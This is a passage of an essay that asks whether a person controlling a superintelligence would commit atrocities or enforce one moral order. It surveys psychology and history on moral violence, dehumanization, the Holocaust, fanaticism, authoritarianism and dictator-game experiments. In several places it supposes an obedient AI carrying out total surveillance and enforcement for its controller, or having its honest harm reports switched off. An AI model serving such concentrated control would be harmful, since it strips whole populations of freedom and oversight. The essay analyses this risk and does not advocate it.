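The anthropologist Alan Fiske and the psychologist Tage Rai think most violence is morally motivated. Their theory starts from the claim that people judge an act by the relationship in which it takes place (Rai and Fiske, 2011). For example, a punch that would be a crime in the street is allowed in a boxing ring.

They describe four moral motives, each belonging to a kind of relationship. Unity is the motive to protect a group whose members share the same fate, and to keep it pure. Hierarchy is the motive to obey superiors and to guide and protect subordinates. Equality is the motive to return like for like, including an eye for an eye. Proportionality is the motive to reward and punish people in proportion to what they have done.

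Any of these motives can call for violence. *Violence is morally motivated to regulate social relationships*, a chapter of Fiske and Rai's book *Virtuous Violence* (2014), proposes that people have a model of what each relationship ought to be, and that perpetrators hurt or kill to make the real relationship match it. The brother who kills his sister believes he is restoring the family's unity. A parent who smacks a defiant child is restoring hierarchy. A clan that loses a man in a feud restores equality by killing one of the other clan's men. Voters who support the death penalty for murder may be asking for proportionality.

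Violence can also begin a relationship or honour one that has ended. Some street gangs beat new recruits before accepting them. In the *Iliad*, Achilles avenges his friend Patroclus by killing Hector, and then kills twelve Trojan captives at Patroclus's funeral pyre because he had promised his dead friend that he would.

It is hard to establish that *most* violence is morally motivated. Much of what we know about perpetrators' motives comes from the perpetrators, who have good reason to sound principled. Fiske and Rai's theory in *The prevailing wisdom* (2014) also uses "moral" broadly, so a husband who beats his wife for disobeying him counts as morally motivated if he feels entitled to do it. Others might say he simply likes being in charge. Fiske and Rai accept that people usually have several motives at once, some of which push against violence. But even if they overstate how common morally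 motivated violence is, a controller of superintelligence would need only one strong enough moral motive to commit an atrocity.

### Switching morality off

An older theory treats morality mainly as a restraint. According to the psychologist Albert Bandura, most people avoid cruelty because they would condemn themselves for it, and those who commit atrocities have found ways to avoid that self-condemnation. He called this moral disengagement. Perpetrators may use a gentler word for killing, shift responsibility to their superiors, play down the harm, blame the victims, or dehumanize them.

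In an experiment that Bandura and colleagues published in 1975, people behaved more aggressively towards a group after hearing it described as a "rotten, animalistic bunch". But Landry, Ghezae and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Uniquely Powerful Impact of Explicit, Blatant Dehumanization* that the description probably also made people dislike the group, which could explain the added aggression.

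The two theories overlap, because Bandura included moral justification among the ways people disengage. But Bandura argued that a noble cause removes an obstacle to violence, while Fiske and Rai argue that it can be the reason someone wants to be violent.

If atrocities happen mainly because perpetrators lose sight of their victims' humanity, an honest AI adviser could help prevent them by describing to the controller of a superintelligence what the victims would feel. But a controller who wants guilty people to suffer might take the same description as confirmation that the punishment would work.

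### Does dehumanization cause violence?

In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) tested these ideas in five experiments with Americans recruited online. They distinguished violence for gain, in which the perpetrator harms someone to achieve something else, from moral violence, in which the perpetrator thinks the victim deserves it. For violence for gain, Behavioral Scientist's *Our Enemies Are Human. That's Why We Want To Kill Them* gives the example of shooting someone to steal their money. The researchers defined dehumanization as failing to recognize another person's mind, including the ability to make plans, feel pain, love and hate.

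The first two experiments were surveys. People who saw less of a mind in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals approved more of sweatshops and animal experiments (a correlation of 0.39), but seeing less of a mind in murderers and enemy soldiers was unrelated to approval of killing them (0.01). Similarly, people who saw less of a mind in Iraqi civilians were more willing to accept drone strikes that killed civilians, but support for strikes on terrorists did not depend on how much of a mind people saw in the terrorists.

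In the third experiment, participants imagined that they could anonymously break a stranger's thumb. Some imagined doing it for $2 million, while others learned that the stranger recruited poor young women into prostitution. The researchers described him either simply as a man or as John, a 29-year-old who was ambitious and imaginative but also high-strung and insecure. The table shows average willingness to break his thumb, from 1 (not willing at all) to 7 (completely willing).

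| Reason | "A man" | John |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 4.64 | 3.90 |
| Punishment | 4.04 | 4.13 |

A short description of John made people less willing to harm him for money, but not less willing to harm him as punishment. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the averages suggest, because a direct test of whether the description had a larger effect in one case than in the other fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.086).

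The last two experiments tested the reverse effect, whether thinking about harming someone changes how human they seem. Participants who imagined pricking a stranger's finger with a pin for $10 saw less of a mind in the stranger than those who imagined no harm. Imagining the same act as punishment for an evil person did not have this effect. When the evil person was asleep, and so seemed to have less of a mind to begin with, imagining the punishment made people see *more* of a mind in him. Rai and colleagues suggest that punishment feels meaningful only if the victim can understand it.

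Landry and colleagues argue that dehumanization has more to do with moral violence than others have claimed. They combined 120 samples from earlier research on support for violence, covering 128,022 people. Dehumanizing a group correlated at 0.35 with supporting violence against it, compared with 0.16 for disliking the group. When the researchers analyzed both together, dehumanization still predicted support for violence, but dislike no longer did.

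They then surveyed Americans and people on both sides of the conflicts between Russians and Ukrainians, Israelis and Palestinians, and Hindus and Muslims in India. In all seven samples, people who dehumanized the other group more were more supportive of extreme violence against it, even after the researchers accounted for several kinds of dislike. Of 1,180 people who rated a group well below fully human, 59 percent said they believed its members truly were less than human.

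The two teams were partly measuring different things. Landry and colleagues asked people to rate groups using a picture of human evolution, from an ape-like ancestor to a modern human. Someone can place a terrorist near the ape and still think he is clever, feels pain and knows what he is doing. In that case, calling him subhuman is a moral accusation, and it can make killing him seem right. *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* also found that people who felt more anger, disgust and contempt towards criminals dehumanized them more.

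Landry and colleagues also reduced support for revenge by showing some Americans an article and video testimony in which Russian soldiers expressed guilt about invading Ukraine and described disobeying orders. On a seven-point scale, these people's support for Ukrainian war crimes against Russian soldiers was 0.59 points lower than that of people who saw nothing. Seeing that an enemy has a conscience may therefore reduce support for revenge more than seeing that he can suffer. But this would not help enemies who felt no remorse, or the enemies of a controller who refused to look at such evidence.

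### Serving a cause

People can also be cruel for a cause without feeling angry at the victim. In experiments by the psychologist Stanley Milgram in the early 1960s, a scientist told volunteers to give another man an electric shock whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the man was an actor. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Milgram concluded that people under authority stop feeling responsible for what they do, which is one of Bandura's forms of disengagement.

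The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that Milgram's volunteers were not simply obeying, and that they continued if they identified more with the scientist and his research than with the man receiving the shocks. When volunteers hesitated, the scientist gave a series of set replies. One was that the experiment required them to continue, and the last was that they had no other choice. Only the last is clearly an order, and in a partial replication by the psychologist Jerry Burger, everyone who heard it refused to go on. Haslam and Reicher also found, from comments Milgram's volunteers wrote afterwards, that many were pleased to have helped science.

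Milgram's results are uncertain evidence for either explanation, because many volunteers suspected the shocks were fake, and those who did were more likely to continue. If Haslam and Reicher are right, though, a person can do terrible things without an authority to blame, as long as the cause seems good enough. A controller of superintelligence would have no superior to obey, but could still believe they were serving a nation, a god or the future of humanity.

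People also refuse to trade some causes for anything, and researchers call these sacred values. In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues published experiments in which Israeli settlers and Palestinians considered hypothetical peace deals. Each deal required them to give up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Adding money or other material benefits made people who held these values angrier and more supportive of violence. They objected less if the other side gave up something it held sacred, even though this brought them no material benefit.

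The controller of a superintelligence could offer every opponent great wealth, but opponents who regard the disputed thing as sacred might take the offer as an insult. The controller might also have sacred values, and giving them up might feel like betrayal even if it involved no material loss. Sincere gestures of respect made compromise easier in the experiments, which gives some hope, but someone with total power has little need to compromise.

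Values about the group may also help explain organized hatred. In a 2021 study, Joe Hoover and colleagues found that hate groups were more common in US counties where people placed more weight on the binding foundations of loyalty, authority and purity. Individuals who valued these more were also more likely to think extreme acts against minorities were justified, partly because they believed the minorities had done something wrong.

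Most people who value loyalty never join a hate group, and a comparison of counties can't show that loyalty causes hatred. But the role of perceived wrongdoing fits Fiske and Rai's theory and suggests that loyalty becomes much more dangerous when people also believe that outsiders have done wrong.

### The murder of Europe's Jews

Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews. Its leaders justified the murders by appealing to values that most people share and to false beliefs about what Jews were doing.

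On 4 October 1943 Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, spoke to senior SS officers in Posen, in occupied Poland. He told them that they had the moral right, and a duty to their people, to kill the Jews, who he claimed wanted to kill them. He praised his men for staying "decent" while they did it. He also said that nobody had the right to take even a watch or a cigarette from the dead, and that men who had done so would be put to death.

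| Shared value | Belief that turned it against Jews | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Protect your own people | Jews were directing the Soviet war effort and planning to destroy Germany | There was no such plot, and Jews were less than 1 percent of Germany's population in 1933 |
| Punish cheats and traitors | Jews had avoided fighting in the First World War and "stabbed Germany in the back" | About 100,000 German Jews served, and about 12,000 died |
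| Keep the group pure | Jews were a disease in the nation's body | Jews were no danger to anyone's health |
| Be loyal and obey | Hitler was always right | Hitler led Germany into a catastrophic war |

Someone who believed everything in the middle column could conclude that mass murder was self-defence without having unusual moral values. But not all the killers needed to believe it. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion offered his roughly 500 men the chance to stay out of a mass shooting at Józefów in Poland, and only about a dozen immediately accepted. The historian Christopher Browning, who studied the battalion, thought many of the others took part because they didn't want to leave an unpleasant job to their comrades, a loyalty they didn't extend to the people they shot.

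*Dehumanization and mass violence* (Landry, Orr and Mere, 2022) looked for dehumanization in 140 pieces of Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945 by counting words that attributed mental states to Jews. Words for feelings, such as "hurt" and "enjoy", became less common in the years before the mass killing began in July 1941, which fits Bandura's theory. After the killing began, words for thinking and planning became more common, which is consistent with propagandists presenting Jews as cunning enemies who deserved to die.

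Both theories may therefore be partly right, and may apply to different people. Rai and colleagues suggest that comparing Jews to rats did more to reduce the German public's sympathy for Jews than to make Nazi officials hate them. The propaganda study is only suggestive, since just 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyse, and most of the missing months came before the killing began.

Other motives contributed. Many Germans took over Jewish homes and businesses, ambitious officials competed to please Hitler, and some guards enjoyed cruelty. But greed alone cannot explain why Germany used trains and soldiers to murder people while it was losing a war. The moral motive made killing a goal in its own right, and a controller with such a goal would still have it after a superintelligence made everyone rich.

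These false beliefs were essential, because people could see the atrocities as self-defence only if they believed in a plot that didn't exist. Correct information was available, but many people avoided it. In 1916 the German army counted its Jewish soldiers after complaints that Jews were avoiding the front, then withheld the results for the rest of the war. Whether a superintelligence could correct such beliefs depends partly on whether its controller wants to know the truth.

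### Ideological fanaticism

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a recent essay that counts deaths from mass violence since 1800, argues that the Holocaust belongs to a pattern of fanatical violence. It defines fanaticism as absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good people and irredeemably evil ones, and a willingness to use any means, including violence. The essay distinguishes fanatics from people with malevolent personalities, since many fanatics sincerely believe they are doing right and would die for their cause. Robespierre, a leader of the French Revolution's Terror, said in 1794: "To punish the oppressors of humanity is clemency; to forgive them is cruelty."

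According to the essay, 116 wars, massacres and other episodes of mass violence since 1800 each killed more than 100,000 people, 266 million in total. The ten worst killed 181 million, and the essay lists fanaticism as a major cause of eight of them. Episodes that each killed more than 500,000 people account for 253 million of the deaths. The essay attributes 174 million of these (69 percent) to fanatics and 40 million (16 percent) to others, with the rest less clear.

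These percentages depend heavily on judgment. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism partly by willingness to use violence, so people who commit mass murder are already likely to count as fanatics. In the comments, an Indonesian scholar argues that ideologies which seem moderate and rational can also lead to mass violence, citing Indonesia's anti-communist purges of 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and 1 million people and had US support. One of the authors replies that fanatical anti-communism drove the killings, and that supporting them violated liberal principles. Another commenter objects that communists make the same excuse for communism.

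The scholar's example is worrying for anyone deciding whom to trust with a superintelligence, whichever side is right. A controller might seem moderate because their society shares their beliefs about who is dangerous, and become violent only when the people they fear seem close to winning.

The essay also reports a survey of 1,084 people in six countries about punishment. Some respondents gave all three of these answers: that if there is no hell, people ought to create one where the wicked would suffer terribly without end; that evil people should suffer unbearable pain "forever"; and that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves this. They made up 11 to 14 percent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

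One percent of humanity is more than 80 million people. Respondents could answer without watching anyone suffer, and many might refuse to create a hell if they really could. But a controller of superintelligence might be able to create one, and would only need to give the order. The wish to punish wrongdoers is a shared value, so someone could give that order without being unusually cruel and regard it as justice.

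### Did most victims die by mistake?

Herd, who is cautiously optimistic about a human controller, argues that most suffering under dictators came from ignorance, incompetence and greed. He says famines caused by bad management killed at least ten times as many people as malice did, though the ratio depends on how one counts deaths that rulers did not want but were willing to accept. In his view, a superintelligence would know how to grow food and would not lie to please its ruler, so the main causes of death would disappear.

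The essay on fanaticism leaves out famines that it considers unintended. It estimates that about 30 million people died in the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward, his attempt to industrialize China rapidly, and another 25 to 30 million died in famines in British India. These two largest cases total at most about 60 million deaths. Deliberate mass violence killed 266 million people, more than four times as many.

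The answer is similar if we count only totalitarian regimes, which control almost every part of life. The essay attributes 153 million deaths from mass violence to them, about five times the toll of the Great Leap famine. It counts the 1932–33 famine in Ukraine as deliberate, on the grounds that Stalin made it worse to crush Ukrainian independence movements. Historians disagree about his intentions, but counting its several million deaths as unintentional would not reverse the comparison. Famines would have had to kill about 1.5 billion people to outnumber these regimes' violent killings ten to one.

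Herd's claim fits some individual rulers better. Mao's famine probably killed several times as many people as his government deliberately executed or beat to death. Hitler's deliberate killing caused far more deaths than his mistakes. The total for mass violence also includes soldiers who died in wars that rulers fought for land or security, and it would be wrong to attribute all of those deaths to malice. A controller who already had everything would have no reason to fight such wars. Some of the totals for 19th-century conflicts also include people who died of hunger and disease.

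So the numbers don't support the claim that mistakes killed far more people than deliberate violence, but they also don't show that most of the violence was malicious. The essay leaves out unintended famines because technology already prevents many deaths from hunger and disease. As technology becomes more powerful, what happens to people will depend more on what those in power want. A superintelligence could prevent a famine that its controller didn't want, but it would also make deliberate killing easier.

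Even the Great Leap famine was more than a mistake. Local officials reported impossibly large harvests to show their loyalty, and the government took grain from villages based on those reports. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote to Mao criticizing the policy. Mao dismissed Peng and began a campaign against others who agreed with him, and the famine continued until 1961.

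## Would a single controller impose one moral order on everyone?

Mao punished Peng Dehuai for criticizing a policy, but governments have also punished people for their private lives. In 1952 a British court convicted the mathematician Alan Turing of "gross indecency" for a relationship with another man, though nobody claimed he had hurt anyone. Turing accepted hormone treatment to stay out of prison. A controller of superintelligence who wanted everyone to live by one moral code could treat billions of people this way without killing any of them.

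### What loyalty, authority and sanctity ask of people

The binding foundations of loyalty, authority and sanctity can make such control seem right. *Do Binding Moral Foundations Predict a Hypothetical Moral Behavior?* associates loyalty with patriotism and sacrifice, but also with watching for betrayal and anger towards deviants. Authority requires obeying superiors and keeping up traditions. Sanctity requires respecting God and natural laws and restraining baser instincts, as Di Santo, Gelfand and colleagues (2022) describe it in *The Moral Foundations of Desired Cultural Tightness*. One sanctity statement in the original moral foundations questionnaire was that people shouldn't do disgusting things "even if no one is harmed".

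Someone who judges acts only by the harm they do to individuals has little reason to stop adults from having consensual sex or a woman from taking off her headscarf. But a person who thinks a community depends on its purity and shared faith may believe that both acts harm everyone in it. To them, leaving the religion is desertion, and mocking it is an attack on what holds the community together.

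Atari and colleagues found the strongest support for these foundations in Africa and the Middle East. The table gives average scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, for seven of the 19 countries they studied.

| Country | Care | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | 4.38 | 4.42 | 4.18 | 4.19 |
| Saudi Arabia | 4.24 | 4.20 | 4.07 | 3.98 |
| Nigeria | 4.32 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 3.80 |
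| Russia | 3.96 | 3.87 | 3.68 | 3.25 |
| France | 4.08 | 3.86 | 3.88 | 3.09 |
| Ireland | 4.01 | 3.29 | 3.49 | 2.51 |
| Japan | 3.03 | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.63 |

Sanctity is the hardest foundation to compare between countries, so small differences in that column mean little. But Egyptians, Saudis and Nigerians scored high on both care and sanctity, so caring about people who suffer evidently doesn't stop people from wanting purity. Care can even be a reason to enforce purity, since a controller who believed that sinners go to hell might forbid sin to protect people from it.

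Some people want severe punishments for private or religious offences. Pew Research Center's *Stoning Adulterers* reports that 82 percent of Muslims in Egypt and in Pakistan favoured stoning people for adultery, as did 70 percent in Jordan and 56 percent in Nigeria. Support for executing people who leave Islam ranged from 51 percent in Nigeria to 86 percent in Jordan. These figures are from about 2010, and opinions may have changed. In a larger survey from about the same time, Pew found that Muslims in many countries wanted Islamic law to be the law of the land, but fewer supported whipping or cutting off hands than supported religious law in family and property disputes.

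Many governments punish religious offences. In 2019, 79 of 198 countries and territories banned blasphemy (Pew Research Center, *Four-in-ten countries and territories worldwide had blasphemy laws in 2019*). Twenty-two outlawed abandoning one's faith (RealClearReligion, *40% of Countries/Territories Had Blasphemy Laws in 2019*, 2022).

### Strict and permissive societies

Societies also differ in how firmly they enforce their norms. *Differences Between Tight and Loose Cultures* (Gelfand et al., 2011) calls a nation "tight" if its norms are strong and it has little tolerance for people who break them, and "loose" if its norms are weak and it tolerates more. The study surveyed 6,823 people in 33 nations between 2000 and 2003, asking, for example, whether others would strongly disapprove of someone who behaved inappropriately. Pakistan, Malaysia and India were the tightest, with scores of 12.3,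 11.8 and 11.0. Ukraine was the loosest at 1.6, followed by Estonia at 2.6.

The researchers also asked how appropriate it was to do each of 12 things, such as singing, flirting or eating, in each of 15 settings, such as a library, a bus or a funeral. People in tighter nations considered fewer of these behaviours appropriate (a correlation of 0.55). Tighter nations were more likely to have autocratic governments and the death penalty, and fewer of their people signed petitions or went to demonstrations.

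A controller could defend strictness by citing its benefits. Tighter nations had fewer murders and burglaries. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* cites evidence that looser societies were less successful at limiting deaths early in the pandemic. A tight society can also be liberal. Norway scored 9.5 for tightness, above China's 7.9, and people can enforce equal treatment of women as strictly as obedience to a father. Each nation's sample was only about 200 people, half of them students, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

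Gelfand and colleagues think danger makes societies tighter, because people who face invasion, famine or disease must coordinate to survive. After accounting for national wealth, they found that tighter nations had suffered more natural disasters (a correlation of 0.47) and more territorial threats from their neighbours since 1918 (0.41). Causation could also run the other way, since a strict, autocratic government may provoke its neighbours.

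Di Santo and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in individuals by asking Italians how strict they wanted their country's norms to be. In a study of 332 students, those who valued loyalty, authority and sanctity more wanted stricter norms, even after the researchers accounted for political views. In a second study, of 111 students, these values predicted who would want stricter norms two months later. In a third, people who felt their society was under threat held these values more strongly, which in turn was linked to wanting stricter norms. The effects were mostly modest, but they suggest that a controller who felt threatened might tighten the rules for everyone.

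### When disagreement feels like a threat

The political psychologist Karen Stenner thinks some people find disagreement itself threatening. Stenner's essay *Authoritarianism* (2020), written for the anti-extremism group HOPE not hate, describes authoritarians as people with a deep need for "oneness and sameness". To identify them without asking about politics, Stenner asks people to choose the more important of two qualities in a child, such as independence and respect for elders, or curiosity and good manners. By this measure, about a third of people in liberal democracies lean authoritarian. In twin studies, genes account for roughly half of the variation in authoritarianism.

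In Stenner's theory, this disposition stays mostly hidden until people see a "normative threat", such as a loss of faith in their leaders or a feeling that their society no longer agrees on anything. Authoritarians then demand censorship, harsher sentences and discrimination against outsiders, while other people tend to become more tolerant. Without such a threat, authoritarians may be hard to tell apart from anyone else, so a controller could seem easygoing for years and turn intolerant only when people began to disagree.

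Stenner's evidence includes a survey of 451 white Americans after the 2016 presidential election. Among left-wing authoritarians, 49 percent of those who felt reassured about the state of their country had voted for Donald Trump, compared with 66 percent of those who saw a normative threat. The sample was small, and a vote for Trump is an indirect measure of intolerance because people had many reasons to choose him.

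Researchers disagree about which threats matter. Some studies have found that threats mainly affect people with weak authoritarian leanings, while *What Are You Afraid of?* proposes that people with weak and strong leanings may both react, but to different kinds of threat. Dolan (2025) reports in *Fear predicts authoritarian attitudes across cultures, with conservatives most affected* that a study of 59 countries found more support for authoritarian government among people who felt threatened by crime, poverty or political instability. Stenner, in contrast, finds that personal troubles such as money worries or illness make authoritarians less intolerant, because they distract them from the state of the group.

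An authoritarian controller who mainly wants protection from danger might relax if a superintelligence provided it. Safety would not satisfy one who mainly wants everyone to be alike. Rich, secure people with powerful technology might invent new religions, families and bodies, and such a controller might find that world more threatening than the present one.

### Why do people make rules without exceptions?

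Rules can also be strict because people would otherwise cheat. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two roommates who each agree to clean when they think it's their turn. If one says she is too busy, the other can't tell whether it's true. A fixed rota solves this problem, but it will sometimes require a roommate to clean when she is sick.

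In their mathematical model, people first choose whether to contribute to a shared project, and others then decide whether to trust them. Each person has a discount factor *δ* between 0 and 1, which measures how much they value the future compared with the present. Contributing normally lowers a person's utility by *γ*, and being trusted raises it by *b*. Some people face real hardship, which makes contributing harm them more than it benefits others. Anyone who shirks without an excuse has a probability *ε* of passing for someone in hardship.

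If the group forgives apparent hardship, people in normal circumstances contribute only if

*δ* ≥ *γ* / ((1 − *ε*)*b*)

If the group accepts no excuses, they contribute if *δ* ≥ *γ*/*b*, which requires less patience. For example, if *γ* is 0.5, *b* is 2 and *ε* is 0.4, the threshold is about 0.42 when excuses are accepted and 0.25 when they aren't. People whose patience falls between the two are opportunists, who shirk only when they can use an excuse. A rigid rule makes them contribute, but it also pushes very patient people to contribute in real hardship, when everyone would be better off if they didn't.

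A superintelligence that could check every excuse would reduce *ε* to zero. Both thresholds would then be 0.25, so a rigid rule would no longer catch any extra opportunists, and a controller could allow justified exceptions without encouraging cheats. This is hopeful, but it applies only to rules that people keep rigid to prevent cheating. A controller who thinks blasphemy is wrong in itself isn't worried about false excuses for it.

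The model has a less hopeful implication for loyalty. In it, people contribute to show that others can trust them, so they contribute under the same conditions even if doing so benefits nobody. Lie-Panis and colleagues conclude that when people doubt each other's loyalty, they may demand costly displays of it even from those with a good excuse. A superintelligence could make everyone rich without ending such demands. A controller who feared betrayal might require salutes, prayers or public confessions solely as displays of loyalty.

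### What complete enforcement would change

Even strict societies usually leave people some freedom, because their governments can't catch everyone. The United States banned the sale of alcohol in 1920, but millions of people kept drinking, and the country repealed the ban in 1933. People also escape strict rules by leaving. About three million people left East Germany before its government built the Berlin Wall in 1961.

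People can also argue for a change in the law. In 1967, after years of campaigning, Parliament legalized private sex between men aged 21 or over in England and Wales. The campaign depended partly on weak enforcement. If the police had caught every gay man, few people would have known a gay couple living an ordinary life, and it would have been harder to convince the public that such couples did no harm.

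A controller could use a superintelligence to watch every home, close every border and silence every critic. Human police sometimes take bribes, feel pity or ignore offences, but an obedient AI would do so only if the controller wanted it to. A controller could also decide what children learn, so that later generations never think of objecting.

Such a society might look gentle. The expected punishment for an offence is the probability of being caught multiplied by the penalty. If the police catch one offender in a hundred and the sentence is ten years, the expected punishment is about five weeks. If they caught every offender, a five-week sentence would give the same expected punishment. A controller could therefore abolish executions and long prison terms and still get nearly complete obedience. There might be hardly any prisoners, but a gay man who never dared to fall in love would have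 lost as much as one who spent a few weeks in prison, and probably more.

### Reasons a controller might hold back

Loyalty, authority and sanctity also impose duties on rulers. A king may restrain himself because he believes that God will judge him or that custom limits what he can take from his subjects. Stenner distinguishes authoritarians from conservatives who simply dislike change, and regards these conservatives as the strongest defence against intolerant movements. A controller who disliked change might leave existing communities alone.

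But priests, nobles and courts have often helped enforce the duties of kings, and nobody could enforce a controller's duties. The controller could also decide what tradition required. An authoritarian controller might not even feel bound by tradition, since Stenner finds that authoritarians will readily overthrow institutions that no longer provide the unity they want.

People who want strict rules don't always want them for everyone. Many of the Muslims who told Pew they supported Islamic law said it should apply only to Muslims. A controller with similar views might let each religious community live by its own rules. That would protect outsiders, but dissenters within each community would still need a way to leave.

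A liberal controller might also impose a moral order. France has banned headscarves in state schools since 2004 in the name of secularism. A controller who cared about children's freedom might forbid parents from raising them in a strict religion, and one who cared about health might ban alcohol and dangerous sports.

Atari and colleagues found evidence that people on both the left and the right can want this kind of control. In their mostly American samples, people who valued sanctity more scored higher on right-wing authoritarianism (a correlation of 0.73), while those who valued equality more scored higher on left-wing authoritarianism (0.58). These correlations are high partly because the questionnaires overlap. Someone who valued equality could still value freedom enough to let others live differently. A controller's commitment to freedom would probably matter more than whether they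 were on the left or the right.

Safety might also reduce the demand for conformity. Lie-Panis and colleagues argue that danger makes people focus on the present, which makes them less reliable partners and leads societies to prefer rigid rules. If so, a superintelligence that ended war, hunger and disease would remove one of the main reasons for such rules.

The effect could be slow, however. Gelfand and colleagues found that a nation's tightness correlated more strongly with its population density in 1500 (0.77) than in 2000 (0.31). This suggests that norms can outlast the conditions that produced them by centuries, though the evidence is weak, because the reported significance level implies that only about a dozen nations had figures for 1500. In ordinary societies, children can gradually abandon norms that no longer serve a purpose. A controller who enforced the old norms completely,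 and perhaps never died, could prevent that.

### How bad would it be?

Most people could still have good lives under an imposed moral order. More than a billion people live in the societies that Gelfand and colleagues found to be tightest, and presumably few of them wish that they and everyone they know had never existed. A superintelligence would also free people living under the imposed order from poverty and disease. For most people, such a life would be far better than extinction.

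The harm would fall mainly on people who didn't fit the controller's moral order, such as gay people, religious dissenters and women who wanted a different life. Suppose a good, free life is worth 1 and not existing is worth 0. If 95 percent of people had lives worth 0.8 and the other 5 percent had miserable lives worth −*k* each, the average would be 0.76 − 0.05*k*. That is better than extinction unless *k* is more than about 15. But some people would reject this averaging because they think no number of comfortable lives could justify persecuting a minority forever.

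A permanent order would also preserve its controller's moral mistakes. If someone had fixed the world's moral rules in 1700, slavery might never have ended. If a controller today permanently ignored the suffering of animals or digital minds, the result could be worse than extinction. Humans could also face something worse than extinction if the controller wanted a hell for the wicked, as some survey respondents did, and counted dissenters as wicked.

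## Do people keep to their values when nothing forces them to?

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of a shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges of Lydia, who finds a ring that makes him invisible. The shepherd uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon argues that anyone with such a ring would do the same, because people behave justly only when they can't get away with injustice. Socrates answers that injustice ruins a person's soul, so people have reason to be just even if they have the ring.

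A controller of superintelligence would be safer from consequences than the shepherd, who still had to hide what he did. No experiment can make anyone that safe, but researchers can remove some of the usual reasons for behaving well, such as the other person's power to retaliate, and see how decently people still behave.

### Giving to someone who can't refuse

In the ultimatum game, players may make fair offers only because they fear refusal. The dictator game removes that fear because the other player can't refuse. One player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a stranger. The two usually don't learn each other's names.

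In *Dictator games: a meta study* (2011), Christoph Engel combined the results of 616 versions of the game. Dictators gave away 28 percent of the money on average, well below what students usually offer in the ultimatum game. About 36 percent gave nothing, 17 percent gave half and 5 percent gave everything. Fear of refusal therefore seems to explain some, but not all, of the generosity in the ultimatum game.

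Most of Engel's dictators were students, who may be less generous than other adults. In *Prosociality in Rural America*, participants gave 47 percent on average.

Herd's argument requires only a little goodwill from a controller, and nearly two thirds of Engel's dictators showed some. Those who gave nothing weren't necessarily callous, since the stranger had lost nothing and they may have preferred to help someone needier. Herd should worry more about how easily people who do give can stop.

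### Giving people an excuse

In an experiment in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2006), participants with sole control over a payout chose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each. According to *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013), 74 percent chose the equal split.

Other dictators could not at first see what the stranger would get. Taking the $6 was equally likely to leave the stranger with $1 or $5, and they could find out which by clicking a button, at no cost. Forty-four percent did not click, and 86 percent of those took the $6. Anyone who cared mainly about what happened to the stranger would have clicked. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people are fair mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

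Sharing responsibility also gave people an excuse to be selfish. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes a version of the dictator game in which two dictators chose at the same time, and the third player did badly only if both were selfish. Each dictator was then much more likely to choose selfishly.

Later studies support the finding about ignorance. *Willful ignorance in social decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) pooled 14 of them and found that 45 percent of 3,332 participants avoided the information, though the rate ranged from 16 to 73 percent. A larger meta-analysis, *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues), found that the chance to stay ignorant reduced altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Larson and Capra, 2009) found the same result when even the experimenters couldn't tell who had chosen what, so people weren't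 just trying to impress the researchers.

Some participants may not have been paying attention. Grossman and Hua also report that far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose ignorance actively, and fewer still when the information appeared unless they declined it. An AI adviser that reported the harm done by each order without being asked might therefore prevent much of that harm. But a controller could turn those reports off, or ask for a prosperous country and tell the AI to leave out the details.

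People can also deceive themselves about what fairness requires. Spiekermann describes an experiment by James Konow in which two people each stuffed ten envelopes, but the experimenter credited one with more money per envelope. Everyone knew the difference was arbitrary. The better-paid person then divided the joint earnings and kept 59 percent on average.

Afterwards, the same people divided money between two strangers in the same situation, with nothing at stake for themselves. They tended to give more to the stranger with the higher rate. People who had not been through the first round split the money equally. Some who had favoured themselves had apparently come to believe that people with the same arbitrary advantage deserved more. A controller who had gained a superintelligence by luck could make the same mistake without feeling greedy.

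### When dictators can take

Ordinary dictator games let people give or keep money, but a controller could also take what others already have. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, gave two students $5 each, gave one of them, the dictator, another $5, and varied what the dictator could do. The last column of the table, calculated from List's averages, shows how much of the money the dictator could allocate went to the other student.

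| What the dictator could do | Dictators who gave | Average result | Share left to the other student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 71% | Gave $1.33 | 27% |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 35% | Gave $0.33 | 22% |
| Give or take up to $5 | 10% | Took $2.48 | 25% |
| Give or take up to $5, all of it earned | 6% | Took $1.00 | 40% |

The option of taking $1 halved the number of dictators who gave. If the dictators in the first version gave because they wanted the other student to have more money, that option should not have stopped them. Zhang and Ortmann reanalysed the studies in Engel's collection in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments* and confirmed that people give less when they can also take.

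The same behaviour looks more generous in the last column. In the first three versions, dictators left the other student about a quarter of what they could have had for themselves. This may be a coincidence, since each version had only 24 to 50 dictators, but people may judge their own generosity against the most selfish thing they could have done. A controller who left others a quarter of what a superintelligence produced would still make the rest of humanity very rich. But a controller could take everything from everyone, and one who judged generosity this way might feel generous for merely letting people live.

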